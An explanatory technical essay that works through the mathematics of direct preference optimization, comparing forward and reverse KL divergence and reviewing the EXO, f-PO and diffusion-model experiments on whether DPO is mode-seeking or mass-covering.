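# Is direct preference optimization mode-seeking or mass-covering?

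## The DPO loss, its target and the two directions of KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then run a reinforcement-learning algorithm against its scores. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs, with a loss that takes a few lines of code. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings, and that many open models and variant methods followed.

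A language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and a peak of that distribution is called a mode. When a prompt has several good answers, the trained model might still produce all of them, or it might settle on one and almost never produce the others. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls a fit that captures one of the peaks mode-seeking, and a fit that covers all of them mode-covering or mass-covering. Researchers have described DPO both ways, starting from the same few equations. Some treat its loss as an approximation to a mass-covering divergence, while others consider it mode-seeking because it lowers the probability of rejected responses.

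### From preference pairs to a target policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for winning and losing). In the standard recipe a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning writes both responses, and a human labeller picks one. To turn such choices into numbers, Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

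p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, and a lead of 2 makes it about 88% certain. Only the difference between the rewards enters. If every response to a prompt gained the same bonus, no choice probability would change.

RLHF then looks for the policy π, that is, the language model seen as a distribution over responses, that maximises

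E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref).

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when p and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The reference policy π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward estimates are trustworthy. Rafailov and colleagues also say it preserves diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

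This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β] = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x), divide by it, and name the result

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

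The quantity to minimise is now KL(π || π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, the best policy is the target, π*. The target probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised, so a small β exaggerates differences in reward and a large β keeps the target close to the reference.

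The algebra also shows that, for any family of policies, maximising the penalised reward is the same problem as minimising KL(π || π*). Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) based their training method, EXO, on this equivalence in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*.

### The loss and its gradient

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. DPO gets around it by running the formula for the target backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

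r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to x. It is exactly the kind of common bonus that the Bradley–Terry model ignores, so it cancels:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The labeller's choices now depend on the target and the reference alone. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π*, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:

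L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l))], with r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The expectation is over the preference pairs, and r̂_θ is the implicit reward. The substitution loses no generality in principle, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that, as long as the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function equals the implicit reward of exactly one policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But the theorem allows the policy to be any distribution, and a real network can represent only some distributions.

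To get the gradient, write u for the difference of implicit rewards inside σ. The derivative of log σ(u) is σ(−u), and π_ref is a constant, so

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

(The paper's appendix swaps the two responses inside σ in its intermediate steps. The version above is the one in the main text, and Lambert arrives at it too.)

Training moves against the gradient, so the term in y_w raises the log-probability of the chosen response and the term in y_l lowers that of the rejected one. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls the second effect a "negative gradient". Supervised fine-tuning on good responses has no such term.

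The factor σ(…) scales both pushes equally. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half. It approaches 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen one's. When the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 4, the factor is about 0.02, and the pair has almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. One sample summary in their appendix ends with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

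### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and there are two ways to measure how far the policy is from the target.

Forward KL: KL(π* || π_θ) = Σ π*(y|x) log(π*(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)), an average over the target.

Reverse KL: KL(π_θ || π*) = Σ π_θ(y|x) log(π_θ(y|x)/π*(y|x)), an average over the policy.

Suppose the target gives a response probability 0.3 and the policy gives it only 0.0001. The response then adds 0.3 × log 3000, or about 2.4, to the forward KL (logarithms are natural throughout), but only −0.0008 to the reverse KL. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the policy often produces a response that has almost no probability under the target, the response adds about 2.4 to the reverse KL and −0.0008 to the forward KL.

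A policy with a low forward KL must therefore give non-negligible probability to everything the target favours, even if that means also favouring poor responses. A policy with a low reverse KL must avoid responses the target rules out, and may drop good ones to do so. This is why forward KL is called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021), a study of the two divergences in reinforcement learning, lists several other names. Forward KL is also called "mean-seeking", and its minimiser the M-projection (M for moment). Reverse KL is also called "zero-forcing", and its minimiser the I-projection (I for information).

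If the policy can equal the target, the direction of the KL divergence does not affect the optimum, because both divergences are zero at π_θ = π* and nowhere else. They also agree to second order near that point. If π_θ = π*(1 + ε) with small ε, both expand to ½ Σ π* ε² plus third-order terms. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, conclude that when one model is trained to imitate another, the two objectives produce the same learning dynamics if the student can reproduce the teacher and starts close to it. The direction matters when the policy cannot match the target, or when it starts far away and training ends before it reaches the target.

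Misspecification is the case in which no parameter setting reproduces the target, and Ji and colleagues consider it the realistic case. A language model writes token by token and normalises its probabilities at every step, whereas the target reweights whole responses by a reward that may depend on anything in them. They cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that token-by-token models cannot capture every distribution reweighted in this way. The proof shows that a gap can exist, but its size for a particular large model and an ordinary reward has to be measured. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument about distillation, where large vocabularies and small student models make sufficient capacity and exact optimisation rare.

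### A three-response example

An example with three responses, A, B and C, shows the difference. Let the reference be uniform, let β = 1, and let A and B have equal rewards, about 3.9 above that of C. The target probabilities are then 0.495 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.01 for C.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Whatever θ is, the probability of A times the probability of B equals the square of the probability of C, so the policy cannot make both A and B more likely than C and therefore cannot match the target.

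With S = 1 + e^θ + e^−θ, the two divergences work out as

KL(π* || π_θ) = log S − 0.742,

KL(π_θ || π*) = θ(e^θ − e^−θ)/S − log S + 0.703 + 3.902/S.

The forward KL is smallest at θ = 0, where S is smallest. Setting the derivative of the reverse KL to zero gives θ(e^θ + e^−θ + 4) = 3.902(e^θ − e^−θ), which has three solutions. The solution at θ = 0 is a local maximum, and the other two, at θ = +3.46 and θ = −3.46, are minima.

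| Distribution | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.742 |
| θ = 0 (forward KL solution) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.905 | 1.099 |
| θ = 3.46 (a reverse KL solution) | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 2.749 | 0.678 | 0.144 |

At θ = −3.46 the figures are the same with A and B exchanged.

The forward solution keeps both good responses but produces the poor one a third of the time. The reverse solution produces one good response 97% of the time and almost never produces the other. If C's reward is set to zero, the average reward is 2.60 for the forward solution and 3.78 for the reverse solution. After subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference, the scores are 2.60 and 2.83. RLHF's objective necessarily ranks the reverse solution higher, because maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising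 the reverse KL.

The term "mean-seeking" also fits this example. If A is at position +1, B at −1 and C at 0, the target's average position is 0. Chan and colleagues note that minimising forward KL matches such averages for exponential families, of which this policy is one. The restricted policy matches the average by spreading its probability evenly around 0, the position of the bad response. Chan and colleagues also point out that forward KL is convex in the parameters of a softmax policy, while reverse KL in general is not. Gradient descent on the forward KL therefore ends at θ = 0 from any start, while on the reverse KL it ends at whichever good response the starting policy favoured.

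Reverse KL does not always concentrate probability. If the target gave C more than about 2.4%, the two outer minima would merge at θ = 0, and both divergences would be lowest when A, B and C had a third each. Zucchet and Linderman saw the same kind of switch in a toy language model with a single softmax layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Training with reverse KL usually left the student less random than the teacher, but left it more random when the teacher was too diffuse or there were too many contexts to fit. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised entropy on average.

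For forward KL, they proved that at any local optimum of a model with a softmax output, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. The values in the table match this, since 0.742 plus 0.356 equals 1.099 up to rounding.

The two directions can also give different results when the policy is free to match the target. Suppose we remove the restriction, give each response its own logit (unnormalised log-probability), and start from a policy with 0.98 on A and 0.01 each on B and C. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to B's logit is π_θ(B) − π*(B) = −0.485. For the reverse KL it is π_θ(B) · [log(π_θ(B)/π*(B)) − KL(π_θ || π*)] = −0.045, about a tenth of that. Both runs will eventually raise B to 0.495, but if they are stopped early, the reverse-KL policy will still be concentrated on A, even though its objective does not favour A over B.

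The two directions of KL can differ less in practice than illustrations with two-peaked targets suggest. When Chan and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents with each direction, forward KL maintained more exploration in simple continuous-action problems, but they found no significant difference with discrete actions or on a suite of benchmarks. They suspect the two performed similarly on the benchmarks because most of the targets there had only one peak.

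### Four divergences that share a name

Much of the confusion about DPO comes from papers that write "the KL" and mean different things.

| Divergence | What it compares | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ \|\| π_ref) | Policy with reference | The penalty in the RLHF objective. Many papers call it a reverse KL because the policy comes first |
| KL(π_θ \|\| π*) | Policy with target, averaged over the policy | Reverse KL, mode-seeking. RLHF minimises it |
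| KL(π* \|\| π_θ) | Policy with target, averaged over the target | Forward KL, mass-covering |
| KL(p* \|\| p_θ) | The true and the modelled chance that one response beats the other in a pair | The DPO loss, up to a constant |

The penalty KL(π_θ || π_ref) helps determine the target but does not measure the policy's distance from it. Chan and colleagues treat that role separately from the question of how to move the policy towards the target. Some authors nevertheless classify DPO by the penalty. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, describes DPO as mode-seeking on this basis.

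The last row follows from the loss in one line. Fix a pair, let p* be the probability that labellers prefer y₁, and let p_θ = σ(r̂_θ(x, y₁) − r̂_θ(x, y₂)) be the model's version of it. Averaged over the labels, the DPO loss on that pair is

−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = KL(p* || p_θ) + H(p*),

where H(p*) is the entropy of the labellers' choice and does not depend on θ. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) works with the sum of these divergences over all pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The true distribution comes first, as in forward KL. But these are distributions over two outcomes, "y₁ wins" and "y₂ wins". In the three-response example the pair A and C has p* = 0.98 and the pair A and B has p* = 0.5, and neither number says how much probability a policy should give to any response. Getting from pairs to a statement about whole policies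 takes a further argument.

One disagreement over the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" is only a difference in notation. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, generalise DPO to a family of divergences that they write with the policy first, D_f(π_θ || π*) = E_{π*}[f(π_θ/π*)]. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives E_{π*}[log(π*/π_θ)], which is the forward KL in the table. They call it "reverse KL" because of their ordering, and they present DPO as the reverse-KL member of the family and EXO as the forward-KL member. Ji and colleagues, who invented EXO, use the two names the other way round. Both papers give the same formula for DPO, and a footnote in *f-PO* warns that its ordering is unconventional.

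## The argument that DPO approximates forward KL

Ji and colleagues extend the argument from single pairs to whole policies by generalising the DPO loss to compare K responses at once. They prove that as K grows without limit, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of a forward KL between policies. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, so if the result carries over to practice, a model that cannot match the target should end up more spread out under DPO than under RLHF.

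### A DPO loss for K responses

RLHF and DPO apply β in different places. In RLHF it divides the reward, and in DPO it multiplies the policy's log-ratio to the reference. Ji and colleagues cover both cases by splitting it into two factors, β_π for the policy and β_r for the reward, with β_π β_r = β. They then define a tempered policy, which is a blend of the policy and the reference:

π̂_θ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x)^β_π · π_ref(y|x)^(1−β_π).

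The generalised objective replaces π_θ with π̂_θ and β with β_r in the RLHF objective. The algebra that turned the RLHF objective into a reverse KL also shows that maximising the generalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π̂_θ || π̂*), where π̂* is a tempered target proportional to π_ref exp(r/β_r).

According to their Theorem 3.1, the split does not change the optimum. If the network can represent any distribution, the optimal π̂_θ equals π̂*, so π_θ^β_π · π_ref^(1−β_π) is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β_r). Dividing by π_ref^(1−β_π) and taking the β_π-th root gives π_θ ∝ π_ref exp(r/(β_π β_r)), the ordinary target π*.

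Now draw K responses to a prompt from the reference and score each with a reward model. The scores and the policy each give a distribution over the K responses:

p_r(i) = exp(r(x, y_i)/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)/β_r),

p_θ(i) = (π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x))^β_π / Σ_j (π_θ(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x))^β_π.

The generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy −Σ_i p_r(i) log p_θ(i), which equals KL(p_r || p_θ) plus a constant. EXO minimises the reverse, KL(p_θ || p_r).

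Ordinary DPO is the case where K = 2 and the soft label p_r becomes a hard label, 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) gives the same reduction, with the hard label as the limit when the reward temperature (β_r in the notation here) goes to zero.

### The limit of many responses

Theorem 3.3 connects DPO with forward KL. The proof uses the fact that π̂_θ/π_ref is proportional to (π_θ/π_ref)^β_π. The constant of proportionality cancels between the numerator and denominator of p_θ(i), so p_θ(i) = w_i / Σ_j w_j, where w_i = π̂_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x).

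The responses are independent draws from π_ref, so averages over them converge to expectations under π_ref:

(1/K) Σ_j w_j → Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π̂_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1,

(1/K) Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)/β_r) → Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β_r) = Z_r(x).

For large K the loss is therefore close to

−(1/K) Σ_i [exp(r(x, y_i)/β_r)/Z_r(x)] · log(w_i/K).

This is again an average over draws from π_ref. The product of π_ref and the square bracket is exactly π̂*, so the expression tends to

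−Σ_y π̂*(y|x) log(π̂_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + log K = KL(π̂* || π̂_θ) − KL(π̂* || π_ref) + log K.

Only the first term on the right depends on θ, so the loss has the same gradient as a forward KL. The theorem is about the gradient rather than the loss because the log K term grows without bound. The argument does not require the network to be able to represent the target.

Applying the same steps to EXO's loss gives KL(π̂_θ || π̂*), whose gradient is −1/β_r times that of the generalised RLHF objective (Theorem 3.2). Together, the two theorems imply that EXO moves the parameters in the direction that reinforcement learning would, but the K-response version of DPO generally does not.

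### What the proof needs

The responses have to be sampled from the reference model. If another model or a person wrote them, the first average no longer tends to 1, and the weights in the second no longer combine into π̂*. Ji and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the reference model on data from the same domain or on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the source of the pairs.

The argument requires soft labels, but a human comparison yields only a winner. If labellers behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices on a given pair average out to the soft label with β_r = 1. The same holds for K responses if labellers pick a favourite with probability proportional to exp(r). It fails when the label is deterministic, for example when a reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner. That corresponds to β_r → 0, where π̂* puts all its probability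 on the responses with the highest reward, so a policy can cover the whole target, as forward KL favours, and still cover very few responses.

The last requirement is that K go to infinity, but ordinary DPO uses K = 2. With only two responses, the sum Σ_j w_j is far from its limit, and the loss depends on the policy only through the difference between their implicit rewards. A later section covers how fast the gradient approaches its limit as K grows.

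### The divergence is between tempered distributions

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem does not give KL(π* || π_θ) for DPO as normally used. Ji and colleagues simplify their discussion by setting β_π = 1 and β_r = β, which makes π̂_θ equal to π_θ. DPO instead sets β_π = β and β_r = 1, so the limit is a forward KL from the distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r) to the tempered policy, which is proportional to π_θ^β · π_ref^(1−β).

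With β = 0.1, the tempered policy is mostly the reference, so small errors in it correspond to large errors in π_θ. If the tempered policy makes one response 10% too likely relative to another, π_θ makes it 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times, too likely.

The three-response example from the previous section shows how this can affect the two directions of KL. The reference is still uniform and the policy is still restricted, but β is now 0.1 and the reward lead of A and B over C falls from 3.9 to 0.39. The target π* is still 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, because it depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. The tempered target is much flatter, at 0.374, 0.374 and 0.253.

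| Distributions compared | Forward KL, θ = 0 | Forward KL, θ = 3.46 | Reverse KL, θ = 0 | Reverse KL, θ = 3.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* and π_θ | 0.356 | 2.749 | 0.905 | 0.678 |
| Tempered versions, β = 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.050 |

Forward and reverse KL between the tempered distributions are both lowest at θ = 0, where the policy gives each response a probability of one third. We would expect the two divergences to nearly agree because the tempered distributions are close together. RLHF would still choose θ = ±3.46 and drop one of the good responses. So the tempering accounts for the whole difference between DPO and RLHF in this example, and reversing the KL while keeping DPO's split of β would not change the optimal θ.

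It depends on the rewards being small. A lead of 0.39 means labellers prefer A to C only 60% of the time. If the lead stays at 3.9 while β falls to 0.1, the tempered target has the same probabilities as the target in the original example, and the two directions differ as much as they did there.

The qualification also applies to EXO, since Theorem 3.2 matches the ordinary RLHF objective only when β_π = 1. Ji and colleagues trained EXO with a reward model on a dialogue task, using four splits of β = 0.05, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the reference model. The split with β_π = 1 had the lowest win rate, at 76.5%, and β_π = 0.5 had the highest, at 83.5%. DPO's split won 81.0%. With only 100 prompts per setting, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the ranking is weak evidence. But it doesn't suggest that matching the RLHF objective exactly was an advantage.

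### The 2024 experiments

Ji and colleagues tested the account on models that were small by 2024 standards. In the most controlled test, GPT-2 large was given the openings of film reviews from the IMDB dataset and had to complete them as positive reviews. The true reward was known because it was defined as the log-odds from a sentiment classifier. They plotted each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model, using 512 openings and four completions of each. A better method gets more reward at the same divergence.

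EXO did better than DPO at every K tested, including K = 2, where both learned from pairs. DPO's results improved when it moved from pairs to K = 4 with soft labels from a reward model, then got worse at K = 8. The EXO paper interprets this drop as the mean-seeking behaviour of forward KL.

The theorem would predict this, since a larger K should bring the loss closer to forward KL. But the result covers only one increase in K, from 4 to 8, on one task. K alone cannot explain the improvement from pairs to K = 4, because the labels changed at the same time. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which compared alignment losses in a common framework, found that the number of responses made little difference to performance in its setup.

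The most direct evidence about the shape of the policy is a plot of density ratios. Ji and colleagues sampled 256 completions from the reference policy for the prompt "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in". They estimated each completion's probability under each trained policy and under the ideal policy, then divided by its probability under the reference. EXO's curve followed the ideal one closely where the reference probability was high. DPO's policy gave too much probability to completions that were unlikely under the reference. Plots for other prompts looked similar.

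This looks like over-coverage, and it appeared in models trained on ordinary pairs, outside the theorem's conditions. But the completions all came from the reference and the estimates were normalised over those 256, so the plot cannot show how much probability either policy had moved to text that the reference almost never generates. The plot also arranges completions only by their log-probability under the reference, so it cannot show whether the unlikely completions that get too much weight fall between two good kinds of answer, where a mean-seeking policy would put probability.

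Ji and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with GPT-4 as the judge, first against the reference model and then against the human-preferred response in the dataset. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

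| Training signal | Method | TL;DR, vs reference | TL;DR, vs chosen | HH, vs reference | HH, vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| Pairs | EXO | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Reward model, K = 4 | DPO | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| Reward model, K = 4 | EXO | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| Reward model | PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |

A lead of 26 points on TL;DR is far too large to be sampling noise, even with 100 prompts. EXO also led its closest competitor on instruction following with ChatGLM2-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 10% according to GPT-4 and 5% according to human annotators. DPO and EXO ran with identical settings in all these tests. However, Ji and colleagues support those settings with a sweep that used EXO, so DPO may have done better with different ones.

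### What a win on pairs can show

The theorem doesn't cover K = 2, so the first two rows of the table aren't enough to show that reverse KL is better than forward KL. To compare them, we have to look at how each loss treats a pair.

As before, u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and DPO's loss is −log σ(u). EXO needs a small number ε to avoid an infinite divergence from a hard label, so it gives the chosen response a label of 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001 in the experiments. Its loss is

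σ(u) log(σ(u)/(1−ε)) + σ(−u) log(σ(−u)/ε).

The derivatives with respect to u are −σ(−u) for DPO and σ(u)σ(−u)(u − 6.9) for EXO, where 6.9 is log((1−ε)/ε).

| u | DPO derivative | EXO derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (model strongly prefers the rejected response) | −0.98 | −0.19 |
| 0 (start of training) | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| 4 (model strongly prefers the chosen response) | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Compared with a pair at u = 0, DPO pushes about twice as hard on a pair that the model has badly wrong, while EXO pushes about a ninth as hard. In effect, EXO mostly ignores pairs that contradict what the model has learned, which is a form of mode-seeking over pairs rather than responses. If some human labels are mistaken, ignoring them may help, and this alone could explain part of EXO's lead on TL;DR and HH. It does not explain the lead on IMDB, where a classifier supplied the labels.

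*ADPO* (2025) introduces a later method that deliberately minimises forward KL within a group of responses. It argues that mode-covering copes better with soft or noisy targets, while reverse KL is "brittle under label noise". The derivatives above suggest that reverse KL copes better with a mislabelled pair when K = 2, at least once the model has learned enough to disagree with the label.

EXO's pair loss also has a different optimum. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) points out that minimising DPO's loss is guaranteed to recover the target, but minimising the pairwise losses of the *f-PO* family, which includes EXO, is not. Suppose a fraction p of labellers prefer y₁. Averaged over their labels, DPO's loss is lowest when u (now y₁'s implicit reward minus y₂'s) equals log(p/(1−p)), the Bradley–Terry value. EXO's is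 lowest when u equals 6.9(2p − 1). For p = 0.6 that is 1.4, where the correct value is 0.4, and for p = 0.9 it is 5.5, where the correct value is 2.2.

So on contested pairs EXO trains the policy toward a stronger preference than the target has, much as lowering β would. This would make the policy more concentrated even without misspecification, when the network can represent the target perfectly. A win rate cannot separate this effect from mode-seeking in the usual sense, because it measures how good the sampled responses are, and a policy that concentrates on good responses will score well whatever the cause.

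A better test is to compare DPO with EXO as K grows. If DPO does worse because it approximates forward KL, the gap between them should widen as the setup comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. On TL;DR, the gap in win rate against the reference model instead narrowed from 26 points with pairs to 18.5 with K = 4, soft labels and responses drawn from the reference model. On HH, it narrowed from 15 points to 8. This is evidence against the explanation but does not refute it, because the reward model may have helped DPO in other ways.

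PPO's results also fit the explanation poorly. In theory PPO follows the same reverse KL as EXO, but against the reference model it scored 11.5 points lower than EXO on TL;DR and 17 points lower on HH, where it also fell behind K-response DPO. Differences in optimisation between methods that share a divergence were evidently as large as many of the differences that Ji and colleagues attribute to the divergence.

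They also concede that a mode-seeking method depends more on the reward model giving its highest scores to the right responses. They favor reverse KL because they think an aligned model should produce responses that score well, and that diversity is worth having only among good responses.

### Larger models

Han and colleagues generalise both theorems. They start directly from DPO's setting, with the tempered policy and the distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r). They show that any f-divergence between these two distributions is lowest when π_θ = π*, and that the K-response version of the loss tends to that divergence as K grows. For DPO, that limit is again the forward KL, which they call the reverse KL.

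Their preferred loss uses the α-divergence, which moves smoothly between EXO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1. On HH dialogues with Pythia-2.8B, trained on pairs, the win rate changed smoothly with α and was highest at α = 0.1, close to EXO. The best setting beat the DPO end by more than 20%. That sweep adds something to the earlier experiments. Their overall comparison does not test DPO against EXO afresh, since they took both sets of figures from Ji and colleagues. (They print 84.5 for EXO with a reward model on TL;DR where Ji and colleagues have 88.5, which matters because their own method scored 87.5.)

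Results on larger models point the other way. Han and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, choosing α separately for each. They also replaced the implicit reward with the one from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over the length of the response. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's responses to a set of instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

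| Model | DPO | SimPO | *f-PO* | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 0.99 |

This comparison has no EXO row, but all four of the best α values are close to 1, the DPO end of the range, whereas the small model did better towards the EXO end. At α = 1, *f-PO* reduces to SimPO's loss, so the gain from SimPO to *f-PO*, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, is roughly the benefit of changing the divergence. Changing the implicit reward, the step from DPO to SimPO, added between 3.8 and 6.4 points.

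For the two instruction-tuned models, the pairs came from the model that training started from, as the theorem requires, and α still ended up near 1. But these runs used SimPO, which drops the reference model, so they do not compare the policies in the theorem and cannot settle whether DPO is mass-covering. They do show that the large advantage of reverse KL on Pythia-2.8B does not hold for preference training in general.

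Kim and colleagues report that losses in the *f-PO* family trade win rate against diversity on dialogues with Pythia-2.8B. This fits the idea that the choice of divergence affects how far a policy spreads, even when training on preference pairs. But their own family of losses, which keeps DPO's optimum and varies how much weight each pair gets, improved on DPO in both win rate and diversity. Weighting pairs differently can therefore raise quality without narrowing the policy.

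### Diffusion models

The argument has also spread to image generation. Diffusion models make an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, and Diffusion-DPO (2024) adapts the DPO loss to these models. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart of Theorem 3.3 for Diffusion-DPO. With many samples from the reference, the gradient of its loss is that of a forward KL between tempered distributions over the whole sequence of denoising steps. Their alternative, DMPO, reverses the KL and is essentially EXO's pair loss for diffusion models.

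The conditions are as restrictive as before. The second theorem, which links DMPO to RLHF, holds for β = 1, but the experiments used values between 100 and 6,000, which absorb the number of steps and a weighting factor. Training used 851,293 pairs of images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, so K was 2. Other models had generated the images.

As with the language models, DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO shrank on stronger image models. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's image scored higher on PickScore, an automatic model of human preference, for 69% to 74% of prompts, depending on the test set. The figure was only 51% to 56% on the larger SDXL and 53% to 55% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

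Forward KL may not be the main reason Diffusion-DPO did poorly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The supervised fine-tuning baseline is trained by maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, yet it got higher average scores than Diffusion-DPO on all three test sets and all five automatic measures. If the direction of the divergence were the main problem, supervised fine-tuning should have done poorly too.

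Li and colleagues demonstrate mode-seeking itself only in a two-dimensional toy problem. They trained a small diffusion model on points from a single Gaussian, then fine-tuned it with preferred points from two Gaussians in a 6 to 4 ratio and rejected points from a third. After Diffusion-DPO, the samples avoided the rejected region but spread fairly evenly over the rest. After DMPO, they gathered around the preferred Gaussian with the larger share of points.

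The theory associates these two behaviours with forward and reverse KL, and here they appeared with pairs. But in the theory they arise when the model is too limited to fit the target, and a small network can normally represent two Gaussians in a plane. The cause is more likely the pair loss, because its optimum and weighting are different, or the point at which training stopped.

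## The argument that the negative gradient makes DPO mode-seeking

The forward-KL result needs many responses per prompt, but ordinary DPO has only two. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (ICML 2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues start instead from the gradient of the pair loss. They argue that the negative gradient, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, makes DPO mode-seeking. They also think it explains why DPO does better than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

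They sort training methods by whether the model learns from responses it generates during training and whether the loss lowers the probability of any response (a negative gradient). PPO has both properties, DPO has only the negative gradient, and supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has neither. They then use three lemmas to label each group as mode-seeking or mode-covering.

According to Lemma 6.1, on-policy methods minimise a regularised reverse KL. For reinforcement learning, this is the equivalence between the RLHF objective and KL(π_θ || π*). The lemma also covers methods that train a model on its own samples, with a weight F that grows with the reward. The proof assumes that these methods optimise the RLHF objective, which is only roughly right. A step on fresh samples follows the gradient of the average weight and includes no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

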